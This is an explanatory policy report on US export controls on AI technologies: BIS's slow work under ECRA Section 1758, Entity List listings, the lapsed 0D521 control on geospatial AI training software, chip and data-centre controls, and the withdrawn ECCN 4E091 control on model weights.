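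BIS also bears some responsibility for this. GAO found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted bureau-wide planning in 2016. Wolf advised that an administration short of staff should ask Congress for more, but that is hard to do convincingly without an estimate of how many people the work needs. BIS officials told GAO that spending limits often led them to cut their requests.

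### Whether the Entity List filled the gap

During the same years, BIS moved much faster against particular buyers. In October 2019, a month before Schumer and Cotton wrote to Ross, it added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. They included SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek, which develop facial or speech recognition AI, and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision.

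These listings did not require BIS to define AI, the problem that had held up the technology controls. For the few customers named, the licence requirement covered even software that was not on the control list, so it was broader than any AI entry BIS was likely to write.

Some of the department's later critics approved of this approach. Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Ross in November 2020 to "applaud" his updates to the export rules, including new restrictions on military end users and on foreign products made with American technology (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2020). McCaul described these as updates under ECRA and did not mention the missing technology lists.

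Rafaelof accepted that the Entity List worked against specific bad actors, but thought that controls on technologies dealt better with the wider risk. For example, if SenseTime, which was on the Entity List, bought a small stake in an American AI start-up, the start-up would need an export licence to share with it any methods that fell under BIS's jurisdiction. A Chinese venture fund that was not on the list could receive the same methods without a licence if the technology was uncontrolled. CFIUS could not use its critical technology powers to review the fund's stake either, because adding a buyer to the Entity List does not make any technology "critical". Joint ventures with unlisted Chinese partners could also continue as before.

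The Entity List is also unilateral, which critics often describe as a weakness in technology controls. According to Wolf, no other country had comparable authority to stop sales of ordinary commercial items to many listed organisations. A listed company could therefore often buy a substitute from a Japanese or European supplier. But the October 2019 listings concerned human rights, where Wolf thought the US was usually right to act alone.

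How much a listing restricts also depends on how many licences the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 states that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. It gives the Trump administration's total for the last three quarters of 2025 as 16. This is one administration's account of its predecessor, but McCaul had already complained about such approvals in 2023.

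Buyer-based controls had a real effect on companies that the US government already distrusted. They did much less about joint ventures and early investments by unlisted companies, the two problems Congress wrote Section 1758 to address.

### The 2022 change of terms

In May 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped trying to distinguish emerging technologies from foundational ones. In a proposal to control four marine toxins, *Commerce Control List* (2022), it said it would call everything it identified a "Section 1758 technology". The toxins occur in nature, so BIS could have called them foundational, but new methods had made them easier to synthesise and purify, so it could also have called them emerging. Classification was also difficult because a technique might be in routine use at one company and still under development at another.

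BIS argued that the law treated the two kinds of technology alike, and that the change would not affect CFIUS reviews. The bureau had held two public consultations on the terms, but it conceded that sorting technologies into categories had "sometimes delayed the imposition of controls".

McCaul called the change in terminology "a blatant attempt" to avoid the law. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul on BIS Decision to Change Terminology, Dodge Statutory Responsibility*, he confirmed Hanke's account of the bargain over joint ventures and said BIS had identified "zero" foundational technologies in four years. BIS had the better legal argument, since a technology gets the same treatment under either name. McCaul's complaint was about oversight, because Congress had asked for foundational controls to deal with joint ventures, and a single label made it harder to see whether BIS had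 produced any.

BIS did use the new label. In January 2023 it added the four toxins to the control list, in a rule that mainly carried out Australia Group decisions (Federal Register, *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings*, 2023). Three months later it proposed controls on machines that synthesise peptides (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Neither measure concerned AI. That December McCaul, by then the committee's chairman, published a review in which he found that BIS had still not written strong regulations under ECRA. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) also lists understaffing among the bureau's problems, a point close to what Wolf had said.

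In GAO's 2025 audit, BIS said that a steering committee with members from the State, Defense and Energy departments now led its work under Section 1758, and that the advisory committee had met roughly every quarter since May 2020. BIS had sent Congress ten reports on the section since 2018. The law requires one at least every 180 days, so about 13 would have been due by then. In its annual report for fiscal year 2025, BIS said it was working to identify critical and emerging technologies and expected new controls to follow, but named none. It reported 142 additions to the Entity List.

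Congress has since considered changing who can start a new control. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, describes 15 export control bills that the House Foreign Affairs Committee scheduled for debate in April 2026. One would let the State, Defense and Energy departments propose controls directly and force a vote among the agencies within 30 days. Another would let BIS hire AI researchers and chip engineers outside the normal civil service rules, and a third, from McCaul, would reform the technical advisory committees. These bills address the slow pace of Section 1758 and BIS's shortage of experts, though FDD Action does not describe any of them as amending the section.

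The senators' 2021 warning that Commerce might lose authority has partly come true without a new law. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. Whether the rule applies depends partly on where a data centre's customers are headquartered. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to act.

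## The January 2020 control on AI software for geospatial imagery

On 6 January 2020 BIS began requiring a licence to export AI software that analysts use to train neural networks to find objects in images of the ground. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) describes this as the first dual-use control explicitly for a kind of AI software. It was a practical test of the argument, made by many commenters, that AI was too diffuse to fit on a control list. Richard Ashooh, the assistant secretary for export administration, signed the rule, which does not mention Ross by name.

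### The 0Y521 series

BIS put the software in the 0Y521 series, a temporary set of codes for items that officials want to control but no existing entry covers. The 0 is the control list's miscellaneous category. The Y is a placeholder for the type of item and becomes D for software, giving 0D521. According to Akin Gump, the 5 marks a unilateral control and the 21 mirrors Category XXI of the State Department's munitions list, which has a similar purpose.

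Commerce can add an item to the series only if the Defense and State departments agree that it gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that there are foreign policy reasons to control it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the series, exporters worried that officials would overuse it. BIS replied in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) that it wanted a "fairly high threshold" and did not expect to list many items. Exporters cannot appeal a listing, but they do not have to guess what might qualify, because an item stays EAR99 until BIS publishes a description of it.

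Each entry lasts one year. eCFR's *Regional stability*, from the government's online code of regulations, sets out what can happen next:

- BIS can move the item to another ECCN.
- BIS can extend the temporary entry for a year, and then for one more, if the United States has already proposed a control to the relevant multilateral regime.
- After three years, the entry can continue only if the under secretary who heads BIS determines that this serves national security or foreign policy.
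- If BIS does none of these things, the item becomes EAR99.

BIS first proposed a firm limit of three years, which some exporters thought too long. It then gave the under secretary the power to grant extensions because negotiations with allies might occasionally take longer. BIS must publish every extension in the Federal Register.

### What ECCN 0D521 covers

The entry applies to software "specially designed" to train one type of AI, a deep convolutional neural network, to analyse geospatial images and point clouds automatically. A convolutional network learns to recognise visual patterns by passing small filters across an image, and a "deep" one does this in many layers. A point cloud is a set of points in a coordinate system, such as a laser scanner produces by measuring distances to surrounding surfaces. The export regulations define "specially designed" through one set of criteria that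 brings an item under a control and another that releases it.

The software must also meet four conditions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) lists. Suppose an analyst wants to find trucks in satellite images:

1. The software has a graphical interface in which the analyst can identify objects. The analyst marks some trucks, which become positive samples, and some things that are not trucks, which become negative samples.
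2. It makes the positive samples more alike by normalising their scale, colour and rotation. For example, it might resize every truck to the same length, even out the lighting and turn them all to face north.
3. It trains the network on both sets of samples until the network can detect trucks.
4. It uses the trained network to find trucks in the imagery, matching the "rotational pattern" of the samples with that of the objects in the image.

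Rotation matters because a truck seen from above can point in any direction, while a truck in a street photograph is nearly always upright.

The control is far more specific than "computer vision", the nearest entry in the 2018 notice, possibly because of how officials find items for the series. According to Akin Gump, they generally do so when a company asks the government to classify a particular product and nobody can find a suitable entry for it. BIS may have written the control by describing one such product in general terms, but it named no product and did not explain what security problem had made the control urgent.

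The three products in this table are imaginary, but they illustrate how an exporter would have applied the entry:

| Test | Labelling and training tool | Same tool without rotational normalisation | General image-recognition library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially designed for this use of geospatial imagery | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelling interface | Yes | Yes | No |
| Normalises scale, colour and rotation | Yes | Scale and colour only | Only if the user programs it |
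| Trains a deep convolutional network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detects objects by rotational pattern | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | 0D521: licence needed | Outside 0D521 | Outside 0D521 |

An American company would have needed a licence to sell the first tool to a Japanese surveying firm, but not the second, unless another entry covered the second tool or the buyer was on the Entity List. The library does not meet several of the control's criteria, and the export regulations would generally not have applied to it at all if its developers had published it for anyone to download.

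So officials could describe a piece of AI software precisely enough for an exporter to classify it. But the second product also shows how easily a developer could write software that falls outside the description. Instead of turning every truck to face north, a developer can train the network on many copies of each truck, turned at random. This routine technique also teaches the network to recognise trucks at any angle, but on a plain reading it is not normalisation. A customer could also combine a labelling program from one supplier with a training program from another, and neither program would meet all four conditions.

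The control also covered only the training software and not, as Akin Gump pointed out, the technology needed to develop it or commodities that used it. A finished network that an American company had trained to find trucks, which a foreign army might well prefer to the training software, would apparently have fallen outside the entry too, because it would have had no labelling interface and would not have trained anything.

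BIS also did not define "geospatial", which could mean only images from satellites and surveillance aircraft, or any data with a location attached. Akin Gump's lawyers wondered whether it might include rooftop security cameras, or even a panoramic phone video with GPS data. They also asked whether matching "rotational patterns" just meant comparing views of an object from different angles, which might be a common feature of image-recognition software. BIS took comments until 6 March 2020 but repeated the four conditions word for word when it renewed the entry in 2022.

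### Licences, foreign staff and self-driving cars

The rule took effect on the day BIS published it. It required a licence for every destination except Canada, so exports to Britain or Japan needed one too. Officials would review each application on its merits, considering whether the export could add to a country's military capabilities in a way that would upset a regional military balance. The only licence exception was for official use by US government agencies and their personnel.

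The usual licensing rule for foreign employees applied to the software's source code, but not to its object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. Akin Gump noted that an engineer on a work visa would need to be covered by a licence "even if the foreign person is the creator of the software". Canadians and permanent US residents were exempt. Commenters had predicted this recruitment problem for a broad AI rule, but here it affected only the few companies whose software met all four conditions.

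Braverman and Wong (2020), in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology*, warned in their subtitle that the rule covered some software for autonomous vehicles. Many self-driving cars scan the road with lasers to produce point clouds, and their developers train neural networks to recognise other vehicles in them. Part of this work could fall under the entry if "geospatial" included street-level scans. The other conditions probably excluded most of it, since a developer would have to combine labelling, rotational normalisation and training in one specially designed product. Still, a company could not tell from the text whether its software was covered, and exporting without a required licence is an offence.

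### Was it an emerging technology control?

Law firms disagreed about whether the rule was an emerging technology control. White & Case's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues First Emerging Technology Control* (2020) described it as the first one. Hogan Lovells' *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) found no apparent direct link to the emerging technologies effort. Akin Gump went further and told clients that the rule was not an emerging technology control "as such". Its alert lists as a contact Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at Commerce when BIS created the 0Y521 series.

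The text of the 2020 rule supports Akin Gump's view. BIS cited ECRA as its general authority but did not mention Section 1758, and it applied the 0Y521 test of a significant advantage rather than the statutory test of a technology "essential" to national security. BIS's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021), which extended the entry, does not mention Section 1758 either.

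BIS later changed how it described the control. By October 2020 the department was including the software in Ross's count of 37 emerging technology controls. In January 2022, under the Biden administration, BIS called the software "an emerging technology" in the title of the second extension and described its earlier actions as "consistent with Section 1758", which is a weaker claim than having acted under that section. The software was an emerging technology in the ordinary sense, and the regulations describe 0Y521 items as typically emerging, but BIS did not control it through the process that Congress created in 2018.

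Akin Gump suspected that BIS chose the 0Y521 procedure over Section 1758 for speed. Section 1758 requires public notice and comment, which the firm thought meant publishing a proposed rule first, while the 0Y521 procedure let BIS act at once. The firm did not expect the choice to have much effect on the content of any final control, because both routes require the government to seek multilateral agreement. The choice also made little difference for CFIUS, because BIS controlled the software to protect regional stability, and foreign investment law already treats items controlled for that reason as critical technologies.

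The choice may have mattered more for how long the control would last. A 0Y521 entry expires automatically if officials do nothing, whereas Section 1758 only provides that they "may" decide, after three years without multilateral agreement, whether national security justifies keeping the control. Akin Gump, however, described both routes as requiring the government to make that decision or abandon the control after three years.

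### Three years, and then EAR99

The United States submitted its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year, which the regulations required for an extension. The group did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic, so it could not consider the proposal. BIS therefore extended the entry to 6 January 2022, in a notice Matthew Borman signed two weeks before Ross left office.

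The members met only to a limited extent in 2021 and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), did not have enough time to discuss the proposal. BIS extended the entry again, to 6 January 2023, so that American officials could continue their effort in 2022. This was the last extension it could make without a decision by the under secretary.

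BIS appears not to have extended the control again. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, in a version current to 12 August 2026, still lists 0D521, with 6 January 2023 as the date when the software would become EAR99. The table's amendment history ends with the January 2022 extension. The software has therefore been EAR99 since 6 January 2023, unless BIS moved it to another ECCN, and there is no sign of that in the table.

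The entry is still in the table, which could mislead an exporter who does not check the date, but this does not mean the control is still in force. The same table still lists an epoxy designed to hide components from X-ray imaging, whose temporary classification had an end date of November 2016.

An American company can therefore probably sell the geospatial software to most customers in China without a licence, though it would still need one to sell to a company on the Entity List, such as SenseTime. The pandemic took away much of the time for negotiation, so the lapse does not prove that the control was a mistake. But officials had considered the software important enough to control immediately and nearly worldwide, and they apparently let the control expire without publishing an explanation.

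### What happened to the other AI entries

BIS went on to restrict some of the other AI fields in its 2018 notice, but not by working through them one at a time. The main results by late November 2026 were:

| Entry in the 2018 notice | Later control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | ECCN 0D521, January 2020 | Apparently lapsed in January 2023 |
| AI chipsets | Advanced chip controls, from October 2022 | In force, with new limits since November 2026 |
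| AI cloud technologies | Limits on supplying chips to data centres with certain foreign customers, November 2026 | In force |
| Neural networks and natural language processing | ECCN 4E091 on model weights, January 2025 | Never enforced; removed in November 2026 |

Chips suit a control list much better than software does because officials can set a limit on measurable performance, though they still have to revise it. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its first limits in October 2022, Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market that fell just below them. BIS tightened the rules a year later, writing in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the changes would further restrict China's ability to obtain technologies for modernising its military.

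By 2026 officials were also worried that Chinese companies could train models on computing power rented from data centres in other countries, using chips that never entered China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it simply by spreading the work across several sites.

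The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or parents can avoid this licence requirement if the exporter meets reporting conditions. As with 0D521, BIS imposed the controls first and asked for comments afterwards. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS relied on ECRA to do so. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still revise the details.

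In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS created ECCN 4E091 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and certain models. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. It relied on this threshold instead of describing what the software did, as 0D521 had. This made the control harder to avoid by removing a feature, but it also made the amount of computation matter more than a model's military use. The control remained in the regulations but had no practical effect.

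Industry and allied governments objected to the Diffusion Rule as a whole, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The licence requirement for weights was still in the published regulations in June 2026. In the November rule, BIS removed 4E091 and most of the Diffusion Rule but kept the restrictions on chips.
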